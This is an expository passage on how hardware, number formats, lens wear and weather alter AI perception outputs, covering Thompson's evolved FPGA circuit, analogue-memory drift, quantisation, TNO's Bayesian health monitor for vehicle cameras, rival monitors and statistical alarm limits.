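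The length of time the software follows each matched point can also be a misleading warning sign. With severe soiling indoors, the average number of matched points per frame fell from 207 to 115, but the software followed each point for longer, 121 frames instead of 106. A monitor that measured only this duration would have reported an improvement. Hefny and colleagues suspect that the dirt happened to cover areas with weaker points.

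## Components that depend on the chip they run on

Moving a model to another chip can change its output even when the input pixels and stored weights stay the same. On ordinary digital chips, the change is usually tiny. In an extreme case from the 1990s, a circuit came to rely on physical properties of the particular piece of silicon on which it had developed.

### A circuit evolved to tell two tones apart

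*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex first presented at a conference in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits into it. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has 64 by 64 cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, whose wiring and operations took 1,800 bits to specify.

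The circuit received a square wave of either 1 or 10 kilohertz and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no clock, which would have made it easy to time the wave, and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the wave lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond. The cells therefore had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

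He used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection:

1. Software created 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst.
3. It scored the string by the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. For the other 49 it picked parents, favouring high scorers, often joined parts of two parents, and flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

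Steps 2 to 4 then repeated for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the level that counts as a logical 1, and the search failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. Thompson then measured the average voltage instead, but the measuring circuit gave slightly different readings for the two tones. A useless circuit that copied its input to its output therefore scored above zero, and the search got stuck there. Thompson recalibrated the score so that such circuits got zero.

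The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. Over later generations, the output went through waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500 it looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Designers follow timing rules that give each gate time to settle at 0 or 1 before its output is used. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the circuit could come to depend on in-between voltages and exact delays.

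### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, a program repeatedly chose a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and retested the circuit. If the score didn't drop, the cell stayed fixed. This left 32 cells that Thompson could not fix without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no signal path to the circuit's output.

In Thompson's paper, holding one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner constant had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Holding the one at the bottom right constant did severe damage. Nothing used the result of its logical operation, but two connections that the circuit used ran through the cell. Popular accounts often overstate these findings, claiming that there were five such cells and that disabling any one of them destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart.

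Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis showed that all of them lay on or next to the path of signals whose timing was critical. Changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tuned the timing.

Nobody still fully understands how the circuit measured time. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the circuit's internal signals differed according to whether the pulse had lasted 50 or 500 microseconds, yet nobody could detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. One guess is that stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

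### Other silicon and other temperatures

Thompson loaded the final 50 strings into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance. Performance also got worse on a different chip of the same model. The popular story that the circuit stopped working anywhere else overstates these results.

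During the search, the temperature of the chip's case had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, whose delays, resistance and capacitance change with temperature.

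The score did not depend on how the circuit worked, so a string of bits got the same credit whether it relied on a logical operation, which every chip of that model performs alike, or on the exact delay of one group of transistors. For the same reason, a model trained on pictures from a single camera can learn to rely on traces that camera leaves in its images. These shortcuts do no harm during the search or training, because the device never changes.

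Other evolved circuits scored well without doing what was intended. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved on FPGAs to switch on and off at a given frequency. They instead ran at a multiple of that frequency, which the measurement could not distinguish from the target because of aliasing. Their frequency also varied with temperature and from chip to chip.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, continued this research on a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. They scored each circuit by counting how often its voltage rose past 2 volts in one second. The best circuit's score corresponded to an error of one hertz. When they kept measuring, its frequency was off by as much as 100 hertz, and its output was a high voltage with irregular dips.

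They also measured how much chips of the same model differ, using a hand-designed circuit that no search had adapted to a particular chip. The circuit was an oscillator, a chain of cells that pass a signal along, and they loaded it into four chips in the same room. It ran at 9.365 MHz on the slowest chip and at 9.912 MHz, about 6% faster, on the fastest. The other two chips were only 0.035 MHz apart. An ordinary digital design tolerates such a difference because its clock leaves enough time for the slowest cells, but a circuit that uses the cells' delays as a timer has no such margin.

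### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson's remedy was to include the variation in the search. In the 1997 paper, he planned to test every string on about ten chips from different production batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance under all these conditions.

Thompson (1998) pursued this goal in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. He had planned to use ten chips but used five, which he kept at the limits of a range of conditions that included temperature, power supply, packaging and the circuit's position on the chip. He then let the final population from the original experiment evolve further under these conditions. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging but falls well short of the guarantee a manufacturer gives for an ordinary digital chip.

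*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a similar experiment, again under varied conditions, in which the evolving circuit could use or ignore a 6-megahertz clock signal. The final circuit used it, and this time a digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, so the circuit no longer depended on physics that the simulation left out. The varied conditions penalised circuits that worked on only one chip, and the clock probably made a portable solution easier to find by providing a stable time reference.

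*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) later applied the approach to a small wheeled robot with a deliberately poor camera, evolving circuits on a 16 by 16 array of configurable transistors to steer it. The robot and its surroundings were simulated during the search, but the transistors were real, so the score reflected how the chip actually behaved. The circuits then worked on the physical robot too. In further experiments, the researchers evolved circuits to work in several areas of the array, which addresses the problem Thompson had when he moved his circuit.

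### Neural networks in analogue memory

Some AI chips use analogue physics on purpose. A neural network spends most of its computation multiplying inputs by stored weights and adding up the products. On a digital chip, much of the energy goes into moving the weights from memory to the processor. An analogue chip can avoid this by doing the arithmetic inside the memory. It stores each weight as the conductance G of a tiny device, which is a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs arrive as voltages V on the rows of a grid. Each device passes a current of G times V, and the currents in a column add up in the shared wire:

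I_j = Σᵢ G_ij V_i

A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between two devices.

The stored conductance never matches the intended weight exactly. Two devices of the same design respond differently to the same programming pulse, and every reading adds some noise. In phase-change memory, which stores a value in the partly crystalline structure of a small piece of material, the conductance also drifts downwards over time. Engineers usually describe this with

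G(t) = G(t₀) · (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement after programming and ν sets the speed of the drift. With an assumed ν of 0.05 and a first measurement after one minute, the conductance is down to 81% after an hour, 70% after a day and 52% after a year.

Devices drift at different rates, so the chip can't restore the original result by multiplying all its outputs by one factor, as it could if the rates were the same. Two devices that start out equal, one with a ν of 0.03 and the other with 0.07, end the year at 67% and 40% of their starting value. No single factor corrects both, just as a new threshold can't repair a mammography AI's ranking. Reprogramming the weights helps until they drift again.

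The harm from such errors depends on the size of the sum. Suppose a column adds 1,000 products of size 1, each with an independent random error of 5%. Most of the errors cancel, so the total is typically off by √1000 × 0.05, or about 1.6. That hardly matters if all the products are positive, because the total is 1,000. But if 510 are positive and 490 negative, the total is 20, and the same error is 8% of it. Errors of that size in many columns and layers can make a network useless if nobody has prepared it for them.

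Developers prepare it with hardware-aware training. For each batch of examples, software adds random errors δ to the weights w, computes the training loss with the disturbed weights, and adjusts w. Over many batches this minimises the average loss, which for small independent errors with variance σ² is approximately

E[L(w + δ)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

The second term is large where a small change in a weight sharply increases the loss, so training moves towards weights that can all be slightly wrong without reducing accuracy much.

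This is Thompson's plan with simulated chips in place of real ones. It is much cheaper, since software can generate a new simulated chip for every batch, but it covers only the errors the developers thought of. If they simulate independent errors, but wire resistance on the real chip weakens whole columns together, the training may do little good. Simulating too much noise also restricts the choice of weights, which can lower accuracy even on a perfect chip.

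### Why digital chips can disagree

A digital chip avoids drift because it treats every voltage as 0 or 1 and restores it to a clean level at each step. Two working chips that perform the same operations in the same order, with the same number format, get the same result. But the operations, their order or the number format often differ between chips, and between programs on the same chip, so the results can differ too.

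Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. The format bfloat16, which is common in AI, keeps eight significant digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of a sum of three numbers then decides the answer:

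(256 + 1) − 256 = 0

(256 − 256) + 1 = 1

Chips often add in a 32-bit format even when the weights use 16 bits, which makes the problem much rarer. It still happens in 32 bits, but with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

A network adds thousands of products to compute a single output value. To save time, a processor divides the sum among many units that work in parallel and then combines their partial results. A processor with a different number of units divides the sum differently. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for a particular chip, may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. Even on one chip, the software may divide the sum differently depending on how many pictures it processes together, so a picture's score can change slightly with the size of the batch.

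The number format sets the scale of these differences:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative error of one rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 24 | 0.000006% |
| 16-bit floating point | 11 | 0.05% |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.4% |

Errors accumulate across a network's layers, although they partly cancel. A 32-bit rounding error is still nearly a million times smaller than the 5% error assumed for the analogue device.

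### Converting a model to fewer bits

Small chips in cars, phones and robots often can't run a model fast enough in its original format, so developers convert it to lower precision, such as 8-bit whole numbers. This step, called quantisation, changes the model far more than adding numbers in a different order does.

In a simple form of quantization, software finds the largest weight in a layer, divides the range into 127 equal steps on each side of zero, and rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight is 1, a step is about 0.008. A weight of 0.5 changes by less than 1%, but a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.0079, which is 21% too low. The errors grow much larger if one unusual weight is 8, because the steps are then 0.063 wide and every weight within about 0.031 of zero becomes zero.

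Developers can limit the damage from rounding by using a separate scale for each part of a layer, or by simulating the rounding during training, which resembles hardware-aware training for analogue chips. They also have to choose a range for the values the network computes in use, usually from a sample of typical images. If that sample contains only clean, well-lit pictures, sunlit dirt on the lens may produce values outside the range, which the chip then clips to the range's limit. A converted model can therefore match the original on clean test images but be more likely to fail when the lens is dirty.

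### From a rounding error to a different decision

A tiny change in a score matters only if the score lies close to the operating threshold. In an invented example, 1% of a detector's scores fall between 0.49 and 0.51, spread evenly, and the threshold is 0.50. If a new chip raises every score by an amount d, the share of decisions that flip is

0.01 × d / 0.02 = 0.5 d

A difference of 0.00001 flips 5 decisions in a million. For a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, with one decision per frame, that is about one flip every two hours. Each flip would usually last for a single frame, so a system that combines several frames before it brakes would hardly be affected. A difference of 0.004, which is more typical of a coarse number format, flips 2 decisions in 1,000.

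Language models can turn a small difference into a large one because they feed their output back in. The model computes a score for every possible next piece of text, picks one and continues from there. If two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change the choice, and everything after it may then differ. Suppose this happens at one step in 10,000. An answer of 200 steps has a 2% chance of diverging, but a long chain of reasoning with 5,000 steps has a 39% chance:

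1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.39

The two answers may both be correct, so average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as happened with photos from different phones. A robot's policy is less vulnerable to these changes because the robot can correct its course with each new picture.

Developers can measure the effect of a new chip by running the same stored inputs on the old and new hardware and counting the decisions that differ. The inputs have to be exact pixel values, not JPEG files. For a digital chip, one such comparison is good evidence about other units of the same model, as long as the compiler, software libraries and number format stay the same. Analogue chips need more testing because each unit has its own errors, which change with temperature and age, so a unit that passes in the factory may fail the same test a year later.

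## A monitor that separates a worn lens from bad weather and an unfit model

Engineers can test two chips on identical pictures, but a car in daily use never encounters the same pedestrians in the same light twice. If its detector starts to find fewer pedestrians, the lens may be scratched, the weather may have worsened, the people may differ from those in the detector's training data, or there may be fewer people on the street.

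In *Meets Expectations* (2026), Borth, Tiemann and Barbini of the Dutch research institute TNO describe a health monitor for automated vehicles that weighs such explanations against each other. The monitor compares the car's performance with what a healthy car should achieve in the current conditions, rather than with a fixed limit.

In an invented example, a car with an unmarked lens recognises 90% of pedestrians at 20 metres in a wet autumn and 96% in a dry spring. Scratches that build up over the winter lower the spring rate by six percentage points to 90%, the same as in autumn, so a monitor with a fixed limit of 88% raises no alarm. A monitor that compared the spring rate with the 96% expected in dry weather would detect the loss. A stricter fixed limit of 92% would also catch the scratches, but it would send every car with an unmarked lens to the workshop in a wet autumn.

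### Fitness as part of a system's health

Engineers usually call a machine healthy if none of its parts has failed. For a system with learned components, Borth and colleagues add fitness, which requires that the component suit its task and surroundings and that the hardware deliver what the component needs. A camera without power fails outright, and someone will investigate. A scratched lens makes the detector miss pedestrians in more pictures, so the car reacts later and is less safe, but there may be no single failure to investigate. Fitness can also drop while the hardware works perfectly. If unicycles become popular, a detector trained without images of them is out of date, and nobody can measure this until a car encounters one.

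The extended definition comes from *Fitness Assessment of AI-Based Systems*, a 2024 paper by Borth, De Oliveira Filho and van der Ploeg. It emphasizes the absence of unnecessary risk, the match between a system's operation and its context, and the health of its information flows. A flow is healthy if good enough information reaches the right part of the system in time for a decision.

In TNO's *Paving the way for safe Autonomous Driving with Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), Borth compares tracing a fault in a software-defined system with tracing one in a light switch. If the light stays off, the cause is the power, the lamp or the wiring. A software-defined system works 99.9% of the time, which makes its rare failures much harder to trace.

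### The network node by node

The monitor uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each node is a variable with several possible states, such as light, moderate or heavy rain. A table at each node gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of its direct causes.

| Node | What it represents | How the monitor gets evidence |
|---|---|---|
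| Rain and fog | Weather between the car and the pedestrian | Conditions during the drive |
| Lens scratches | Wear at the front of the camera | Usually inferred, but an inspection can settle it |
| Contrast | How clearly a pedestrian stands out from the background, from 0 to 100 | Measured in the pictures |
| Noise | Random variation in the digital picture | Measured in the pictures |
| AI fitness | The contrast the detector needs | Experiments with the detector |
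| Detection | How often the detector finds pedestrians | Recorded during the drive |

Rain, fog, scratches and dirt all scatter light and lower image contrast. Borth and colleagues start from contrast because it strongly influences whether a detector succeeds. The network also has nodes for hardware such as the car's computers. It is part of a larger network that covers other sensors, image sharpness and objects that hide one another.

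In a simplified version with weather R, scratches S, contrast C, noise N, the detector's needs A and detection D, the probability of any combination of states is

P(R, S, C, N, A, D) = P(R) · P(S) · P(N) · P(A) · P(C | R, S) · P(D | C, N, A)

With five states per node, the separate tables need 770 entries, whereas a single table for all six nodes would need 15,625. The formula also assumes, importantly for the diagnosis, that weather and scratches affect detection only through contrast. Once the contrast is known, knowing whether it is raining does not change the expected detection rate.

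### How evidence travels in both directions

To make a forecast, an engineer sets the causes and calculates the effects. Heavy rain makes low contrast more likely, which in turn makes missed pedestrians more likely. For a diagnosis, the calculation runs against the arrows, using Bayes' rule:

P(H | e) = P(e | H) · P(H) / P(e)

Here H is a possible cause and e is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the cause before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, P(H | e), is its probability afterwards.

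Suppose that 5% of lenses are scratched. Detection is poor on a given drive with probability 0.6 if the lens is scratched and 0.1 if it is not. After a drive with poor detection, the probability of a scratched lens is

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 24%

A scratch is now almost five times as likely as before, but weather or chance is still the more likely cause. If the drive was dry, however, an unscratched lens would do badly with a probability of only 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the posterior probability of a scratch would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019), or 61%.

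The original 0.1 is an average over all weather. If it rains on a fifth of drives and the figure without rain is 0.02, the figure for rain is 0.42, since 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.1. For simplicity, the figure for a scratched lens stays at 0.6 throughout.

| Weather on the drive | Poor detection if scratched | Poor detection if not | Probability that the lens is scratched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.6 | 0.10 | 24% |
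| Dry | 0.6 | 0.02 | 61% |
| Rain | 0.6 | 0.42 | 7% |

Rain has no effect on whether the lens is scratched, but it is enough to explain the poor detection, so the probability of a scratch falls back almost to the original 5%. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away".

The result depends heavily on the numbers in the tables. If 1% of lenses are scratched, the posterior probability of a scratch after one dry drive with poor detection is 23% instead of 61%. A second such drive would raise the 61% to 98%, but only if the two drives are independent given the state of the lens. If the car took the same badly lit road both times, the second drive adds much less evidence.

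Evidence often doesn't fit a single label such as "dry" or "poor". A car may record enough contrast in 70% of its pictures and too little in the rest. Borth and colleagues enter the whole distribution as soft evidence, which also lets them account for unreliable sensors and uncertain expert judgements. They call this approach performance diagnosis because it starts from a success rate rather than a breakdown. The same reasoning applies to an industrial printer that ejects too many sheets. The software may have wrong data about the paper, the unit that warms and moistens the sheets may be faulty, or the building may be too damp for the printer.

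### Checking performance without true labels

The monitor can't calculate the share of pedestrians that the car detected, because nobody knows how many there were. Borth and colleagues give the example of a stretch of road where a car should meet 8 to 10 pedestrians but detects only 4. Some pedestrians may have been hidden, or fewer people may have been out.

A total over many stretches shows a real drop more reliably than a single count does. If the count on such a stretch averages 9 and varies purely by chance, a car with no fault will find four or fewer about once in 18 drives. Over 100 stretches, the expected total is 900 and the typical variation is only 30, so a lasting drop of 10% stands out. Comparing cars across a fleet can show whether the streets have become emptier or one car has a problem. This works less well after a software update to the whole fleet, because every car's count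 can drop at once.

The monitor can get a quicker answer by looking back at earlier pictures. When the car recognises a pedestrian at 10 metres, the pedestrian was presumably 20 metres away a moment earlier. The monitor keeps a short record of the detector's confidence in each picture and of the car's path, so it can reconstruct the detection rate at each distance. At 50 km/h, the car covers those ten metres in 0.72 seconds, and a camera running at 30 pictures a second takes about 21 pictures in that time. If a healthy system should recognise the pedestrian in 19 of them but this one did so in only 9, and there was no heavy rain, something is wrong.

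Such a check includes only the people the car eventually found, so it omits the worst failures. Suppose a damaged lens makes the car miss 20 of 100 pedestrians entirely and recognise the other 80 in 90% of the pictures. The reconstructed rate is 90%, although the true rate over all 100 is 72%.

A detection can also be late without any fault in the system, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated a rainy night scene in which a parked ambulance partly hid an object, and found that perception became late and unstable. A monitor that doesn't account for such obstructions will wrongly attribute the late detections to the lens.

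A monitor can also compare a sensor's output with that of other sensors and observers. In an experiment in *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019), a vehicle compared its own detections with a list from a roadside unit. When the unit failed to report a bicycle that the vehicle had detected, the unit's estimated reliability dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as later reports matched. Because the method judges the unit against the vehicle's own detections, the unit's estimated reliability would also have dropped if the vehicle had reported a bicycle that wasn't there and the unit had correctly left it out.

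### Blaming the camera or the model

Contrast and noise are properties of the picture that the camera passes to the detector, so measuring them splits the diagnosis into two parts. Borth and colleagues first check whether the picture quality is as good as it should be in the recorded weather. If contrast is low and neither rain nor fog explains it, lens scratches are the likely cause. If contrast is fine but there is too much noise, they suspect the electronics or software that digitise and enhance the picture.

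They then check whether picture quality explains the detection rate. If it does, the detector is probably working, but the hardware is not producing good enough pictures for it. If the pictures were good enough and the detector still missed people, the fault is in the model. It may need clearer pictures than it should, or its training data may have lacked the kind of people now in front of the camera, such as children.

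The paper works through one example of each outcome. In the first, the researchers entered a detection rate that was too low, rain within the operational design domain, a lens without intense scratching, and a detector that typically works from a contrast of 20 out of 100. The network calculated that the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the useful signal relative to the noise, was lower than expected for more than 53% of the input. This points to the lens or the signal processing. Because the lens had no heavy scratching and the rain was too light to matter, Borth and colleagues narrow the cause to noise or, less probably, a hardware glitch.

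The 53% is an inference that depends on the figure of 20. If the detector needed a contrast of 30 instead, it could miss the same number of pedestrians without any excess noise, and a workshop might replace a good camera.

In the second example, a contrast of 25 should always be enough according to the original network. With new evidence, the probability that it was not enough came to about 60%. The researchers interpreted this as a fitness problem in the model, which needs better pictures than expected. If dedicated tests rule that out, the remaining explanation is unsuitable training data.

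This is diagnosis by elimination, so the network can wrongly attribute an error to the model when it doesn't include the real cause. For example, a water drop can distort a pedestrian's outline while leaving the contrast nearly unchanged. The small network would then attribute the missed detection to the detector, although the larger network might catch the problem through its sharpness node. A change of chip would also appear as a model fault, because the images stay the same.

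### Forecasting wear and trying out replacements

Scratches don't heal, so a diagnosis of today's lens can serve as the starting point for a forecast. Borth and colleagues give a general formula for physical wear:

D(t) = D₀ + k · tⁿ

D₀ is the present wear, k is the rate, and n is an exponent found by experiment, which is 1 if wear grows steadily. A lens might have a wear of 20 on an invented scale of 0 to 100 and a rate of 1.5, with time in months. After eight months, its wear would be 32 if n is 1 but 54 if n is 1.5. After one month, it would be 21.5 in both cases, so a short period of observation isn't enough to determine n. The formula also describes gradual abrasion better than a chip from a stone, and it doesn't fit mud, which a washer can remove.

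The researchers enter the predicted wear into the network as a distribution, because its future value is uncertain, and adjust the weather to the coming season. They can also work out in which conditions the worn system would fail and how often those conditions occur. In a hypothetical example, the worn lens is inadequate on half of all drives in heavy rain and adequate on all other drives. If heavy rain falls on 4% of drives in summer and 12% in autumn, the share of drives with inadequate detection rises from 2% to 6%. An operator who accepts at most 3% can keep the camera through the summer but has to replace it before autumn. A forecast of the lens's remaining life alone would miss this, because the lens may be no more worn in September than in August.

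Replacing a part changes the network itself. Finding an unscratched lens on a car suggests that the car has driven little and that its other parts are probably also in good condition, but fitting a new lens to an old car doesn't make the other parts any newer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator for such interventions. Written do(x), it sets a node to a chosen state and removes the arrows leading into it, so that the change affects the node's consequences but not its causes.

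Borth and colleagues can also replace a whole part of the network, such as the noise table when a less noisy camera is fitted or the detection table when the detector changes. To get figures for a detection table, they compared versions of the YOLO detector at 223 locations in a driving simulator, with pedestrians 19.5 to 20.5 metres away. They scored each version by intersection over union, which here measures the overlap between the detector's box and the true one. A larger version did significantly better but was slower, so it may lose some of the braking distance it gains by recognising people earlier. The test covers only a single distance, so it can't show which version would be better at 50 metres.

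### Simulated tables and missing alarm rates

The detector's probabilities come from experiments, because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what conditions it needs to work well. The experiments use the CARLA simulator and Virtual KITTI 2, a collection of computer-generated street scenes. Tests with mud have shown that artificial dirt can be a poor substitute for real dirt, and the same may be true of simulated scratches. Errors in the probability tables carry over directly into the diagnosis. If the probability of poor detection with an unscratched lens on a real dry road were 0.08 instead of 0.02, the posterior in the earlier example would be 28% instead of 61%.

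People also have to decide which nodes and arrows the network contains. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect and lets an engineer correct one table without rebuilding the rest, but the monitor can only find causes somebody has thought of. Borth and colleagues combine the network with monitors of the surroundings and with drift detection, which looks for lasting changes in the data. These might reveal that something unforeseen has changed, but a person would still have to add the cause to the network.

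The most important gap is that the paper gives no rates of false or missed alarms. Borth and colleagues say they use the method for automated vehicles and that the example comes from a larger network in productive use, but they report no trial on lenses with known wear. An operator could run one fairly simply by fitting some cars with lenses that have measured scratches and others with new lenses, driving them in all weathers, and counting how often the monitor identified the right cause.

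Other accounts from TNO also describe unfinished work. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) combines a model of fitness with a probabilistic description of the operational design domain and an analysis of how AI can fail, but calls the result only an outline. TNO's *Safety assessment of automated driving* says that TNO "is constructing" its detailed probabilistic model. Tiemann's *Modeling Uncertainty in AI-Based Perception for Safer Autonomy*, presented at a trade conference in June 2026, calls the approach Fitness-for-Purpose Analytics and describes it as a tool for testing and risk assessment. The wider field is at a similar stage. Safety assessment of automated vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated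 Driving Systems* (2026).

### Rival monitors

Some competing monitors do come with measured error rates, though the figures need careful reading. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a small network to estimate the type and severity of 12 image faults from a single picture. The severities s, each between 0 and 1, are then combined into a health index:

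H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^wᵢ

The weights w make some faults count more than others. A severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.52 when something blocks the lens (w = 1.84), but only to 0.76 when the corners are darkened (w = 0.77). Because the factors are multiplied, one severe fault can make the index low.

The monitor warned when the index fell below 0.8. As the simulated faults grew worse, it warned for all 12 fault types, but the object detector lost a fifth of its accuracy in only seven. For this detector, the warnings about the other five were false alarms. They occurred partly because the index reaches zero at full severity whether or not the detector loses accuracy. In the other seven types, the warning came before that loss by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. That scale has no fixed relation to time, so the result doesn't show how many seconds of warning a driver would get.

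On real pictures, Aher's monitor identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. It has no category for scratches, and Aher lists long-term ageing of the sensor among the faults it doesn't cover. It also assesses each picture alone, without taking into account the weather or the car's past performance. The two approaches could be combined by using the monitor's estimates of fog or blur as soft evidence in a network like TNO's.

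*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes software that learns readable rules from data instead of having experts draw the causal links. The software groups driving pictures by weather, surroundings, time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast, then learns in which groups a detector tends to miss objects. It found ten groups in 6,127 pictures and marked two as unreliable. One consisted of very dark pictures of city streets on clear nights. An engineer can use the rule to decide when to distrust the detector, but not to determine whether the darkness came from the street or the camera.

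Salvi and colleagues claim in their summary that their monitor improved safety more than other monitors did while preserving availability, but the paper's tables are less favourable. For misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the safety gain was zero, and the monitor needlessly rejected the detector's output on 3.2% of the pictures. A neural network used for comparison gained 0.5 percentage points in safety but needlessly rejected 77%, which would make the car almost unusable. For misses of all kinds, the monitor's safety gain was only 1.75 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain there because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. Dangerous misses occurred in about 0.5% of the pictures, or roughly 11, which is too few to rank the monitors.

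*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses the more general problem of locating faults within a perception system. It organises diagnostic information in a graph and offers several algorithms for finding the fault, some based on fixed logic and others on probability or learning. It also derives guarantees for what the algorithms can detect and identify, which TNO's paper doesn't attempt. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) tested a monitor for camera and lidar on a model car in a laboratory, but the evaluation was qualitative.

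*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested driving models that explain their decisions in words. It compared each model's explanation for a clean picture with its explanation for a disturbed version, and treated a change as an alarm. In every condition, at least 79% of the alarms coincided with a shift of more than five metres in the planned path, but the method missed many of these dangerous shifts when the disturbance was severe. A car on the road has no clean version of the picture to compare with, so the paper suggests comparing explanations from one moment to the next, which might reveal a sudden splash of mud. Scratches that build up over months would change too little between two pictures to raise the alarm, so detecting them still requires a longer record and an expectation of how well a healthy camera should perform.

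## Setting the alarm and deciding when to intervene

An operator has to decide how far a reading may drift before someone investigates, and how probable a fault must be before someone replaces the part. If a monitor puts the probability of a scratched lens at 61%, for example, the operator has to weigh the price of a new lens against the risk that a scratched one could lead to a pedestrian's death. The operator can settle both questions before the first alarm, using some statistics and a comparison of the consequences of each choice.

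### From a baseline to a repair

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record a baseline for each device while it is in good order.
2. Choose the signals to watch.
3. Set an alarm limit for each signal.
4. After an alarm, trace the cause to the scene, the imaging chain, the model or the chip.
5. Clean, recalibrate, repair, retrain or withdraw the system.
6. Verify that the signals have returned to the baseline.
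7. Start again at step 1 after every change of hardware or software.

Each device needs its own baseline, because even X-ray units of the same model differ in their software and settings. Two recordings make later diagnosis much easier. A photograph of a printed test card under fixed light checks the lens, the sensor and the image processing. A set of pictures stored with their exact pixel values checks the AI model and the chip when the operator runs it through the model again. If the test card looks worse but the stored pictures still get the same scores, the fault is in the lens, the sensor or the image processing. Neither recording reveals a change in the surroundings, so the baseline also needs some weeks of data from ordinary use, ideally from more than one season.

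Comparing each month with the one before hides slow wear, although it reduces the number of alarms caused by the seasons. If scratches lower the average contrast by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, neighbouring months differ little, but after a year the contrast is 1.2 standard deviations below the original baseline. Operators should also compare any baseline recorded after an update with the old one before adopting it, because otherwise the new baseline will hide any harm the update caused.

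| Signal | Example | Time until a change shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Contrast, sharpness, noise | Seconds to days | Does not react to a new chip or an unfit model |
| Input statistics | Spread of grey values or of a network's features | Hours to weeks | Reacts to harmless changes, such as snow |
| Output rates | Pedestrians per kilometre, women recalled per week | Days to months | Also reacts when the streets or the patients change |
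| Labelled samples | Confirmed cancers, pedestrians that people marked by hand | Weeks to years | Expensive, and often too few cases |

Only labelled samples measure accuracy directly, but they often arrive too late to give a warning, as in Aberdeen. A sensible approach is to monitor the fast signals continuously and use the labelled samples to check whether the change that set off an alarm has affected accuracy.

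### Comparing recent pictures with old ones

A two-sample test estimates how easily chance alone could explain the difference between two sets of measurements. One set comes from the baseline and the other from recent use. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, needs a single number per picture, such as its contrast. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

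where F(x) is the share of pictures with a value of x or less. If both sets contain n independent pictures and nothing has changed, D exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n) only 5% of the time. A larger D therefore triggers the alarm.

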